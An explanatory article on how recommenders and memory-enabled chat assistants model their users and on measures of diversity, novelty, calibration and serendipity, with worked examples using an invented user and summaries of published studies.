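# Measuring Diversity and Serendipity in Conversational Assistants That Remember Their Users

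## How recommenders and assistants build a picture of their users

A recommender system is software that scores the items in a catalogue for a particular user and shows the best-scoring ones, usually as a ranked list. Online shops, video sites and music services use them. A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a chat interface to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write replies. Early assistants kept no information from earlier conversations, but assistants now keep notes on their users and draw on them when answering. People have long worried that a recommender that adapts to a user may show that user a narrower range of things, and the same worry now applies to assistants.

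Researchers measure whether a recommender's suggestions serve the user's present need (relevance), differ from one another (diversity), and are unfamiliar (novelty), and whether any are both unexpected and welcome (serendipity). How far these measures apply to assistants depends partly on how each system builds its user model, which is whatever the system has stored or inferred about a person and uses to shape what it shows or says.

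Ruth, an invented user, is vegetarian and cycles most weeks. On a Friday evening she wants to know what to do at the weekend, so she tries an events app and then an assistant.

### The recommender's loop

The app starts with a catalogue of, say, 5,000 local events. It also has a record of what Ruth clicked, booked, rated or scrolled past. She has never told the app that she cycles, but she has booked two group rides.

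The app uses the catalogue and the record to compute a score for each event, typically an estimate of how likely Ruth is to click on it or book it. Some of the evidence comes from similarities between events, such as a third group ride's resemblance to the first two. The rest comes from other users' behaviour. If users who book group rides also tend to book open-air cinema, the cinema's score rises for Ruth, even though a film has little in common with a bicycle ride. Engineers call this second method collaborative filtering. Scoring every item carefully takes too long in a very large catalogue, so big services often use a fast method to pick a few hundred candidates and a slower one to score them.

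The app then sorts the events by score and shows Ruth the top ten. She books one and ignores the other nine, and the app records all ten responses for next time.

In this loop, the app learns how Ruth reacts to the ten events it shows her and nothing about the other 4,990. If it never shows her a pottery class, it can't record any evidence that she would have enjoyed pottery. The filter-bubble claim, that personalization narrows what people see more than their own choices would, starts from this gap in the evidence.

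### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the rank discount

Many recommenders represent each user and item as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data so that similar things get similar lists. A real embedding may have hundreds of numbers, and usually nobody can say what any one of them means. In a simplified example with two numbers, the first runs from indoors (negative) to outdoors (positive), and the second is higher the more an event involves food. Ruth's embedding is (3, 1), so she has a strong preference for outdoor events and a milder one for events involving food.

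Each embedding is an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow, √(u₁² + … + uₙ²). The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. For Ruth and a group ride at (4, 0), the numerator is 3×4 + 1×0 = 12, the lengths are √10 and 4, and the cosine is about 0.95.

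An arrow's length doesn't affect the cosine, so a ride at (8, 0) would have the same cosine with Ruth as the group ride. Some recommenders use only the dot product, the top line of the formula, so a longer arrow raises the score. Researchers often measure distance as 1 minus the cosine, which puts the group ride and a street-food market at (1, 3) about 0.68 apart.

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so evaluations usually give less weight to lower items. The standard rank discount multiplies each item's value by 1/log₂(rank + 1).

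| Event | Embedding | Cosine with Ruth | Rank | Rank discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ride | (4, 0) | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Street-food market | (1, 3) | 0.60 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Baking class | (−1, 3) | 0.00 | 3 | 0.50 |

The discount falls to 0.29 by the tenth place. It is best known for its use in discounted cumulative gain, which multiplies each item's relevance by its discount and adds up the results. Suppose the market is the only one of the three events that Ruth would enjoy this weekend. With relevance 1 for the market and 0 for the others, this list scores 0.63, and it would score 1 if the market came first. The logarithm is a convention, and Ruth's attention may well fall off faster on a phone that shows two events at a time.

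### An assistant's memory, step by step

A language model doesn't retain anything from earlier conversations. It writes each reply from the text in its input, called the prompt, so anything about the user that should affect the reply has to be there. An assistant's memory is text about the user that the assistant keeps between conversations and later adds to the prompt.

An assistant that remembers its users first extracts facts from their chats. Suppose Ruth asks for a packed lunch to take on a 60-kilometre bike ride and mentions that she eats no meat. Either the model itself or a separate process that goes over the chat afterwards writes down "User is vegetarian" and "User goes on long bike rides", and the system stores those lines under her account. When she asks "What should I do this weekend?" some weeks later, the software adds some of the stored text to the prompt along with her question.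 The model itself has not changed, so without that text it would answer Ruth as it would answer a stranger. Researchers can use that answer as a no-memory baseline, meaning the same model's answer to the same question with nothing about the user in its input.

A system can add stored text to the prompt in two ways. It may keep a profile, a short summary of the user's traits and preferences, and insert the whole profile into every conversation. Or it may retrieve passages from past conversations. A common method is to turn the passages and the new question into embeddings, then copy in the few passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question.

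Including the whole profile tends to give the model irrelevant details, such as "vegetarian, cyclist" when Ruth asks about her tax return. Retrieval tends to fail differently, because it selects passages that resemble the question, and resemblance is a weak guide to usefulness. If Ruth's question contains the word "weekend", the system might retrieve an old chat about the weekend her mother spent in hospital.

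### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes a memory from many past chats. A rebuilt version became the basis of the whole memory system in 2026. This version also revises stored memories. After the trip, for example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went.

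OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other material that memory can draw on, including custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a memory summary, the closest thing ChatGPT has to a visible profile, though OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details the system can still use. ChatGPT searches the history only when more context seems likely to help. A temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting leaves out memories and custom instructions, so it gives an ordinary user something close to a no-memory baseline.

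Claude writes its memory during the chat as short files on separate topics, which the user can open, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns that on. A gluten allergy is one of its examples of what the setting would let Claude keep. Claude also has retrieval in the sense above. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users on paid plans can ask Claude to search past conversations, and that the search appears as a step in the chat. An older version of memory, still used on Enterprise plans, rewrites a profile synthesized from the user's chats every 24 hours and places the whole profile in the context of every new conversation outside a project.

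Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the assistant's Memory setting, which is on by default and picks up details and preferences from past chats. A separate, optional feature lets Gemini use data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. According to Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini first determines whether instructions, past chats or app data could help with a given prompt. The feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

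*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's input limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for relevant pieces and puts a selection of them into the model's input, a technique Google calls context packing.

Gemini writes some of the information it stores about a user. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the content Gemini generates. Since November 2026, users have been able to inspect more of the stored information. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts remembered details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United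 States, but Keverenge also found it working in a browser on a free account abroad.

Because these memories are text, people can move them between assistants. To bring a memory to Gemini, the user pastes a prompt from Google into the old assistant, then copies the resulting summary into Gemini. This wouldn't work with (3, 1), which has no meaning outside the app that computed it. Ruth can also read "User is vegetarian" and immediately tell whether it is true.

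### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored about its users, whereas company pages describe how memory is supposed to work. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers analysed the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the website Prolific, who had requested their data and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 of the 80 were men.

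The researchers searched these records for calls to the "bio" tool, which wrote memories, and traced each call back to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the donors.

Dash and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT started 96% of the memories without a request from the user. They searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", found an explicit request behind 84 memories, and attributed the rest to the system. This method would miss requests phrased in other words. The terms they list are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of requests may be higher than 4%. It would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the memories.

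Just over half of the memories, 52%, had psychological content, meaning they referred to someone's mental states. OpenAI's model GPT-4o labelled the memories, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels 93% of the time on average on a smaller sample. Much of the psychological material is less intimate than that label suggests. Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded emotions. A note that Ruth wants to ride further this summer would count as a desire. Some material was more personal, though, and one entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Desires and goals also last longer than moods, so they are more useful for personalizing an answer months later.

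The finding that 84% of memories were grounded in what the user said needs careful interpretation. Grounding was measured by word overlap, the fraction of a memory's words that also appear in the user's full history. The overlap was 47% when memories were compared only with the message that triggered them. The full history also includes earlier memories, so a new memory that repeats an old mistake would count as well grounded.

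A second test comes closer to measuring whether the memories were true of the user. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation and the earlier history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because the fact was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. Others arose because ChatGPT inferred slightly more than the user had said. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is probable but unstated. In a similar example from Venkatachary, a user buys heavy-metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and the receipt could lead Gemini to suggest more concerts. Recommenders could always make the same mistake, since a purchase record does not show who the item was for.

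The sample is small and covers one product at one stage of its design. The bio tool wrote individual notes during a chat, much like the saved memories that OpenAI now treats as the legacy system. Users probably initiate even less of what is remembered under the background process that replaced them, but this cannot be determined from these data.

### Selecting and writing

Ruth's events app can only show her events that somebody organized. It may rank the pottery class 3,000th, but the class is still in the catalogue, and anyone with access could compare the ten events she saw with the other 4,990.

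The assistant answers the same question with a plan: a ride to the reservoir on Saturday, lunch at a café with good vegetarian food, and a quiet Sunday with a bread recipe. That plan did not exist until she asked. The two lines in its memory of her may have affected the choice and order of activities, the reasons given for each suggestion, and the alternatives left out. Dash and colleagues distinguish older platforms, which mediate between people who make things and people who consume them, from assistants, which take part in the conversation and can craft arguments and frame choices.

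An assistant that searches the web works partly like a recommender, because it selects from what others have written. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use a stored location or dietary preference to refine the search query, so Ruth's diet could remove restaurants before the model has any results to choose from. The model still composes the reply, and there is no catalogue of the weekends it could have proposed. To find out what the assistant's memory changed, Ruth would have to ask the same question with memory switched off, probably more than once, because the model's answers vary between attempts anyway.

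## Diversity: how much the items in a list differ

Suppose Ruth asks her events app about the weekend and it shows her ten group rides. She might enjoy any one of them, but together they are a poor answer. Scoring each event separately would not show that the list lacks variety, so diversity measures score the whole list. Different measures often rank the same two lists differently.

### Comparing items in pairs

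The best-known measure began with book recommendations. An Amazon customer who had bought many of Hermann Hesse's books could get a top five consisting only of more Hesse. In response, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, proposed intra-list similarity. It takes any function that scores the similarity of two items and adds up the scores for every pair in the list L:

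ILS(L) = Σ sim(i, j), over all pairs in L

A higher total similarity between pairs of items means less diversity. Because the total depends on the number of pairs, most researchers now report the average similarity instead. If similarities run from 0 to 1, subtracting the average from 1 gives the mean pairwise distance, also called intra-list distance.

Suppose films A and B are heist films with a similarity of 0.9, and C is a romantic comedy with a similarity of 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B. The mean distance (one minus similarity) is 0.1 for a list of A and B, and 0.8 for a list of A and C. For all three films it is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.53. Adding B to the list of A and C therefore lowers the score by a third, even though the viewer still has both of the original films.

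Mean distance also tends to be higher when a list is drawn from the extremes. If the items lie along a line, it is highest when half the list comes from each end, which leaves two clumps of near-duplicates with nothing in between. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that this can happen, then found in film and shopping data that maximizing mean distance often selected very similar or even identical items. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give an example with 16 points in a square, where placing four points on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91 and spreading them over the square gives 0.71.

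One alternative is dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in the list. It is zero whenever the list contains a duplicate, but the closest pair alone determines the score. The list ABC scores 0.1, the same as AB, so adding C has no effect. Ohsaka and Togashi conclude that dispersion is often a good target for software that builds lists, but not necessarily a good way to measure them. They consider mean distance unsuitable for both purposes.

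### Counting topics

Where a catalogue has genre or topic labels, a researcher can simply count how many topics a list covers. Topic coverage is easy to understand, but nine heist films and one comedy cover as many topics as five of each. Shannon entropy takes the proportions into account:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of the list that belongs to topic g. With natural logarithms, the even list has an entropy of 0.69 and the lopsided one 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is 2 for the even list and about 1.4 for the lopsided one. But entropy treats all labels as equally different, so a list of half heist films and half spy films scores the same as a list of half heist films and half nature documentaries.

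Search engines face a related problem when a query has several possible meanings. Alpha-nDCG, a measure from that field, extends the discounted cumulative gain described earlier by reducing the credit for repetition. The item at rank k earns

gain(k) = Σ rel(k, t) · (1 − α)^c(t, k), summed over topics t

where rel(k, t) is 1 if the item is relevant to topic t and 0 otherwise, and c(t, k) is the number of earlier items that were relevant to the same topic. Suppose α is 0.5 and the user would enjoy all three films. In the order A, B, C, the second heist film earns half credit, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.50, about 1.82. In the order A, C, B, the total is 1.88, the best possible. Dividing by the best total gives 0.97 and 1.

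Alpha-nDCG thus depends on order, unlike mean distance and entropy, and gives no credit to irrelevant items. But the evaluator must know in advance which topics the user might want, and there is no agreed list of what Ruth could mean by "What should I do this weekend?" Ohsaka and Togashi leave such measures out of their comparison because they require this knowledge.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) applies the idea of an effective number to pairwise similarities, so it needs no labels. The calculation starts with a square table of similarities, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of items, n. The eigenvalues λ of the table are numbers that show how far the items vary in independent directions, and here they add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

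VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A list of n identical items scores 1, and a list of n items with no similarity to one another scores n.

| List | Intra-list similarity | Mean distance | Dispersion | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| A, C | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| A, B, C | 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.08 |

Adding film B to A and C raises the Vendi score slightly, which seems right because B adds a little variety. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants of the score, some more sensitive to rare items and others more sensitive to duplicates.

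The Vendi score can fall when one item in a list becomes more different from the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show this with three items on a circle, compared by cosine similarity. When they move one item further from both of the others, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. This can happen because vectors pointing in opposite directions lie along the same line, so a pair of exact opposites scores 1, the same as a pair of duplicates.

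They set out three requirements for a diversity measure. Increasing the distance between two items should raise the score, replacing a duplicate with a non-duplicate should always raise it, and tiny changes in distance should not make it jump. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but computing them takes too long to be practical.

The Vendi score also tends to rise with the number of items, so an answer with twelve suggestions will tend to score higher than one with three. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had to cut sets of opinions written by language models to equal size by repeated random sampling before comparing their Vendi scores. Yao chose mean pairwise distance as the main measure because it does not depend on sample size in this way.

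In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) instead advise against using mean pairwise distance. They assembled collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one property at a time: the number of topics (variety), how evenly the sentences were spread across topics (balance), or how different the topics were from one another (disparity). They checked whether each of 21 measures put five collections in the right order. Graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The Vendi score reached 0.77, and mean distance did worse. No measure responded to only one of the three properties.

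A list of ten films is very different from 10,000 sentences, so the advice may not carry over to recommendations. The results also depended on the model that produced the embeddings. Mean distance detected variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another, but with a third it detected only balance well.

### What people notice

Ziegler and colleagues surveyed members of BookCrossing, a site for exchanging books, to learn whether readers noticed the differences. Over three weeks, 2,125 people completed the survey. Each person received one list of ten books, made with one of two forms of collaborative filtering at one of six levels of diversification, from 0% to 90%. The percentage was the weight the software gave to a book's difference from those already on the list, and the remaining weight went to its predicted appeal. Readers rated the books and the list as a whole,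 and said whether the list reflected a broad or narrow range of their interests.

Item-based filtering recommends books whose ratings resemble those of books the reader already likes. With this algorithm, the perceived range rose sharply between 0% and 30% diversification and then barely changed up to 90%, although intra-list similarity kept falling. With the other algorithm, user-based filtering, which finds readers with similar tastes, the perceived range rose gradually throughout. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that people notice variety only up to a point. Ratings of individual books were low at high levels of diversification, so they also suggest that readers who disliked the books gave the range a lower rating too, but the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

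Overall satisfaction with the item-based lists peaked at about 40% diversification, and at 90% it was lower than with no diversification at all. The evidence for the peak is modest, because it was significant only at the loose threshold of 0.1. Diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction with the user-based lists. Across all the lists, the ratings of individual books and the perceived range both helped predict satisfaction, and together they explained about 30% of its variation. The changes that readers liked were small, because diversification of up to 40% replaced at most three of the ten books on average.

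Whether a diversity measure matches people's impressions depends on how it calculates similarity. In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) showed 531 people lists of seven films or seven recipes. They calculated similarity either from embeddings learned from users' ratings or from descriptions of the items (genres for films; ingredients and cooking directions for recipes).

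Intra-list similarity computed from embeddings tracked people's impressions of how diverse the film lists were. Participants rated the most varied of the ordinary recommendation lists 4.05 out of 5 for diversity, the least varied 3.17, and a list of Batman films 2.37. The ordinary recipe lists, however, did not differ significantly in perceived diversity. When computed from descriptions, the measure tracked impressions of recipes but not of films, even though participants cited genre most often when explaining how they had judged the films.

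Only 55 people took part in the genre study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even where the measures worked, people did not distinguish the most varied list from the moderately varied one. Changing the order of the items made no detectable difference, though it might in a longer list.

### One user's list and everyone's lists

A service can also measure how varied its recommendations are across all its users. Catalogue coverage is the share of items that appear in at least one user's list. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, shows how unevenly the service distributes places among items:

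G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of items in the catalogue and xᵢ is the number of lists that contain item i. The index is 0 if every item appears equally often and approaches 1 as a few items take nearly all the places.

Suppose a film service has two users, Ruth and Omar, and a catalogue of two heist films and two comedies. Two films have a similarity of 0.9 if they are in the same genre and 0.2 otherwise.

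| | Ruth sees | Omar sees | Mean distance in each list | Coverage | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | Both heist films | Both comedies | 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
| New system | Heist 1, Comedy 1 | Heist 1, Comedy 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.5 |

The new system gives each person a more varied list, but it no longer shows half the catalogue to anyone. Real services could make a similar change by recommending popular items. In the recipe experiment by Jesse and colleagues, a list drawn from the 100 most popular recipes had the lowest intra-list similarity of all when they used embeddings. A service could show that one list to everyone and still score well on diversity for each user.

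Researchers use "diversity" to mean both how much the items in one person's list differ and how widely recommendations are spread across all available items. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) tested the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and measured diversity only by item coverage and the Gini index. GPT-4 matched or surpassed conventional recommenders on these measures, but they don't show whether any one person received a varied list.

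### Calibration

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) proposes that a list should reflect the user's interests in proportion. If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a list of ten should contain about seven romances and three action films. Mean distance, entropy and the Vendi score don't take the user's interests into account.

Recommenders that aim only for accuracy tend not to produce this mix. Suppose a system knows only the user's genre proportions. It will be right 70% of the time if it always predicts romance, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. The most accurate list therefore has ten romances and nothing from the user's smaller interest.

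Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q̃(g)], with q̃(g) = (1 − α) q(g) + α p(g)

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a genre is missing from the list. Steck sets it to 0.01, and it is unrelated to the α in alpha-nDCG. A score of 0 means perfect calibration. For this user, the seven-three list scores 0, an even split scores 0.08 and ten romances score 1.13.

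The even split is the most diverse list possible with two genres, and here it is also fairly well calibrated. It is less well calibrated for a user with one strong interest. If the history contains 95 romances and 5 action films, the even split scores 0.49, worse than the 0.18 for ten romances, because it implies that the user likes both genres equally. Nine romances and one action film would score 0.02.

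If a user has watched only one genre, a perfectly calibrated list contains only that genre. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) warn that calibration can reduce diversity for such users and that old preferences may no longer be relevant. A calibrated list would also reproduce errors in the history, such as a present for a brother mistaken for the user's own taste.

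Steck suggests mixing the user's proportions with a second distribution that gives every genre some weight, so that the list includes a few things the user has never tried. Someone must then decide how much weight to give untried genres, and this can't be determined from the user's history.

### Bad items and competing distances

Suppose the app offers Ruth three events that don't interest her: a dental conference, a seminar on funeral planning and a tour of a sewage works. The list would score high on mean distance, entropy and the Vendi score, because these measure only how much the items differ. A high diversity score therefore means little without a relevance score.

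The choice of distance can also reverse a ranking. Suppose film A is Korean, while B and C are French. Measured by genre, B and C are the more diverse pair, with a distance of 0.7 against 0.1 for A and B. Measured by country, A and B are more diverse, with a distance of 1 against 0 for B and C. Both distances are valid, but they measure different kinds of diversity. Other distances reflect arbitrary choices in how items were classified. The Amazon book taxonomy that Ziegler and colleagues used sorted some fiction by the author's initial, so two science-fiction novels could count as closer because their authors' surnames began with the same letter.

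A list can also vary in every respect that the researcher measured and still be uniform in one that matters more. For example, five news articles about politics, business, health, sport and the arts might all argue that the government spends too much. Their topic entropy is the highest possible for a list of five, but they give the reader only one viewpoint.

### Diversity with a democratic aim

Some researchers argue that general-purpose diversity measures are inadequate for news. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) examines the role news recommenders can play in a democracy and how much diversity is enough. It proposes deriving the measures from an account of what democracy needs. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) lists the five resulting measures: calibration, fragmentation (how far different users' recommendations diverge), representation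 (the balance of opinions), activation (whether the tone stirs people up) and alternative voices (the presence of minority perspectives). RADio, a framework that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues published in 2022, expresses these as divergences between distributions and can give more weight to articles near the top of the list.

Fragmentation shows why evaluators need to decide what a recommender is for before judging its diversity score. Someone who thinks democracy depends on citizens debating the same issues will want low fragmentation, while someone who thinks it depends on people being free to follow their own interests can accept high fragmentation.

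Any such aim can be disputed, and it is unclear why a publisher's or a researcher's view of democracy should prevail. The measures cannot settle this. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that RADio scores run from 0 to 1, and that neither high nor low scores are inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025) tests a news recommender on a dataset in which political parties and positive and negative stories do not appear equally often, so it counts a large divergence from the dataset as success. An editor who wanted recommendations to reflect what journalists had published would count the same result as failure.

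The reply is correct, but it applies to intra-list distance too. Measuring news diversity by topic treats differences of topic as more important than differences of viewpoint, and a researcher may make that choice only because topic labels were available. If the aim is stated, critics can at least see what they disagree with. A film service can reasonably let viewers decide how much variety they want. This is harder to defend for news, because a reader who wants to hear from only one party may be satisfied with a list that scores badly on a democratic measure.

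## Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity

A list can be diverse and still contain only things the user already knows. Ruth's app might suggest a group ride, a street-food market and a film festival when all three are already in her diary. A researcher has to compare the events with information outside the list to notice the problem.

Novelty can be judged against what people in general know or against what a particular user knows. Unexpectedness is how far an item departs from what the user expects, and serendipity also requires the user to value the item. Researchers often use these words differently, and *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that published definitions of the three overlap heavily and sometimes coincide.

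### Two kinds of novelty

Popularity-based novelty treats an item as more novel if fewer people have it. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) measures this with self-information:

I(i) = −log₂(k / u)

Here u is the number of users and k is the number who have collected item i. Suppose Ruth's app has 10,000 users. A carnival that 5,000 of them have booked scores 1 bit, and a ride that 10 have booked scores about 10 bits. Each time the number of users who have booked an item halves, its score rises by one bit. A list's score is the average of its items' scores.

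The formula should use the share of people who know about an item, but a service usually has only the share who have bought, booked or rated it. Few people book opera, so it would score as very novel even though almost everyone has heard of it.

User-based novelty is an item's distance from the user's history. Ruth has booked two group rides, both with the embedding (4, 0) from the earlier example. A third ride is at cosine distance 0 from those rides, the street-food market at 0.68 and the baking class at 1.32.

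For a longer history, a researcher can use either the average distance or the distance to the nearest item. If Ruth had also been to one food market, a second market would have an average distance of 0.46 and a nearest distance of 0. The nearest distance seems closer to how familiarity works, because one visit is enough to know what a food market is like. *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018) makes a similar point with two users who receive the same recommendation, which surprises the user who has never met anything like it more than the user who knows a similar item.

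The two kinds of novelty can rank the same systems in opposite orders. In *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, Vargas and Castells (2011) compared several recommenders on a million film ratings. A recommender that matched films by genre scored higher than collaborative filtering on popularity-based novelty but lower on distance from the user's history, because it found obscure films of the kinds each person already watched. Collaborative filtering needs plenty of ratings, so it favoured popular films, but its recommendations differed more from what each person had watched.

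### Why random lists score well

Most events in a large catalogue are obscure, and most are unlike anything Ruth has booked. An app that picked events at random would therefore score high on both kinds of novelty. In experiments by Vargas and Castells, random recommendations ranked at or near the top on every unweighted measure of novelty and diversity.

Their solution is to count an item's novelty only to the extent that the user is likely to see the item and like it:

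score = C · Σ disc(k) · p(rel | iₖ, u) · nov(iₖ | θ)

The item at rank k is iₖ. The rank discount disc(k) represents the chance that the user looks that far down the list, p(rel | iₖ, u) is the chance that user u finds the item relevant, and C is a constant that keeps scores comparable. The last term is the item's novelty relative to a context, θ. The formula gives popularity-based novelty if θ is everybody's ratings, distance from the user's history if θ is that history, and a weighted version of mean pairwise distance if θ is the rest of the list, so it covers both novelty and diversity.

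Vargas and Castells illustrate the weights with two lists of ten items from a system with 1,000 users. An item's novelty here is the share of users who have not rated it. In both lists the user likes the first seven items and dislikes the last three. One list opens with items that every user has rated, and the other with items that only ten have rated.

| Weights used | Famous items first | Obscure items first |
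|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rank and relevance | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Without weights, the list that opens with famous items scores higher because it has one more obscure item, even though that item is near the bottom and the user doesn't like it. Relevance weights remove that advantage. Adding the rank discount puts the other list ahead because its obscure items are nearer the top, where the user will probably see them.

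The effect was large in real data too. When Vargas and Castells reordered film recommendations to favour unpopular titles, the unweighted novelty score rose from 0.91 to 0.99, but the relevance-weighted score fell from 0.067 to 0.016.

The relevance weights came from ratings that the researchers had held back for testing. A film the user had never rated got only a small weight, and a film the user has never heard of is bound to be unrated. Relevance weighting therefore lowers the score for some real discoveries as well as for noise.

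### A formula for serendipity

To measure unexpectedness, a researcher needs some stand-in for what the user expects. Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a primitive recommender that works from the same data. Whatever the real system suggests and the primitive one doesn't is unexpected:

UNEXP = RS \ PM

RS is the set of items from the real system, PM is the set from the primitive model, and the backslash means "leave out". Serendipity is then the share of the unexpected items that the user finds useful:

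SRDP = Σ u(i) / N, over the N items in UNEXP

Here u(i) is 1 if the user finds item i useful and 0 if not. Suppose the app shows Ruth ten events, and the primitive model would have suggested six of them. If she finds one of the other four useful, the score is 0.25.

Because N counts only the unexpected items, the score does not measure how much serendipity a list contains. A list of nine obvious events and one welcome surprise scores 1, while a list of two obvious events and eight surprises, four of them welcome, scores 0.5. Dividing by the length of the list instead of N would give 0.1 and 0.4.

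The choice of primitive model matters even more. Binst and Smets (2026) report in *The Serendiptionnaire* that researchers often use a recommender that suggests popular items. That choice conflicts with Ge and colleagues' own example of a fan of action films. They argue that an action film he has never heard of is novel but not serendipitous, because he might have found it himself, while a documentary he unexpectedly enjoys is serendipitous. But if the primitive model suggests only popular films, the unknown action film also counts as unexpected, and if he likes it, the formula treats it the same as the documentary.

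Three events for Ruth illustrate the definitions. One is a small club's weekly ride. She joined the club in person, so the app has no record of her membership. Another is a seminar on funeral planning, which I place at (−2, 0) on the earlier scale.

The last is the town carnival, at (1, 3). Half the app's users have booked it, but Ruth has just moved to the town and has never heard of it.

| Event | Popularity-based novelty | Distance from history | Serendipitous by the formula, with a popularity baseline | Ruth's reaction |
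|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club ride | 10 bits | 0 | Yes | Likes it, but goes every week |
| Funeral seminar | 10 bits | 2 | No, because it isn't useful | Surprised and put off |
| Carnival | 1 bit | 0.68 | No, because it is popular | Surprised and delighted |

The formula gets only the seminar right, and it gets that right because Ruth herself judged whether the seminar was useful. Both novelty measures give the seminar a top score. With a primitive model that suggests whatever most resembles Ruth's past bookings, the club ride would become expected and the carnival unexpected, and the formula would get all three right. But that model, like any baseline built from the app's records, can't account for what Ruth learned elsewhere, so it would fail on a play she had already seen with a friend who bought the tickets.

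### What users report

Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, surveyed 475 users of the film site MovieLens about films those users had recently rated 3.5 stars or higher. For each user, they chose the least popular of these films, which the user was more likely to have discovered on the site. The answers covered 2,146 user-film pairs.

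The survey distinguished two kinds of novelty and four kinds of unexpectedness. A film was novel if the user first heard of it from MovieLens, or if MovieLens influenced their decision to watch it. It was unexpected if the user had not expected to enjoy it, would not normally have found it on their own, thought it unlike their usual films, or was surprised that MovieLens would recommend it. Pairing each kind of novelty with each kind of unexpectedness gives eight definitions of serendipity. The narrowest fitted 63 films and the broadest 181, while 302 films (14%) met at least one definition.

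Under seven of the eight definitions of serendipity, users were more likely to say that a serendipitous film had broadened their preferences. They were not significantly more satisfied with serendipitous films than with the other films they had rated well, whichever definition was used. They were less satisfied with films they had not expected to enjoy. Users gave all these answers from memory, sometimes about films they had watched more than six months before.

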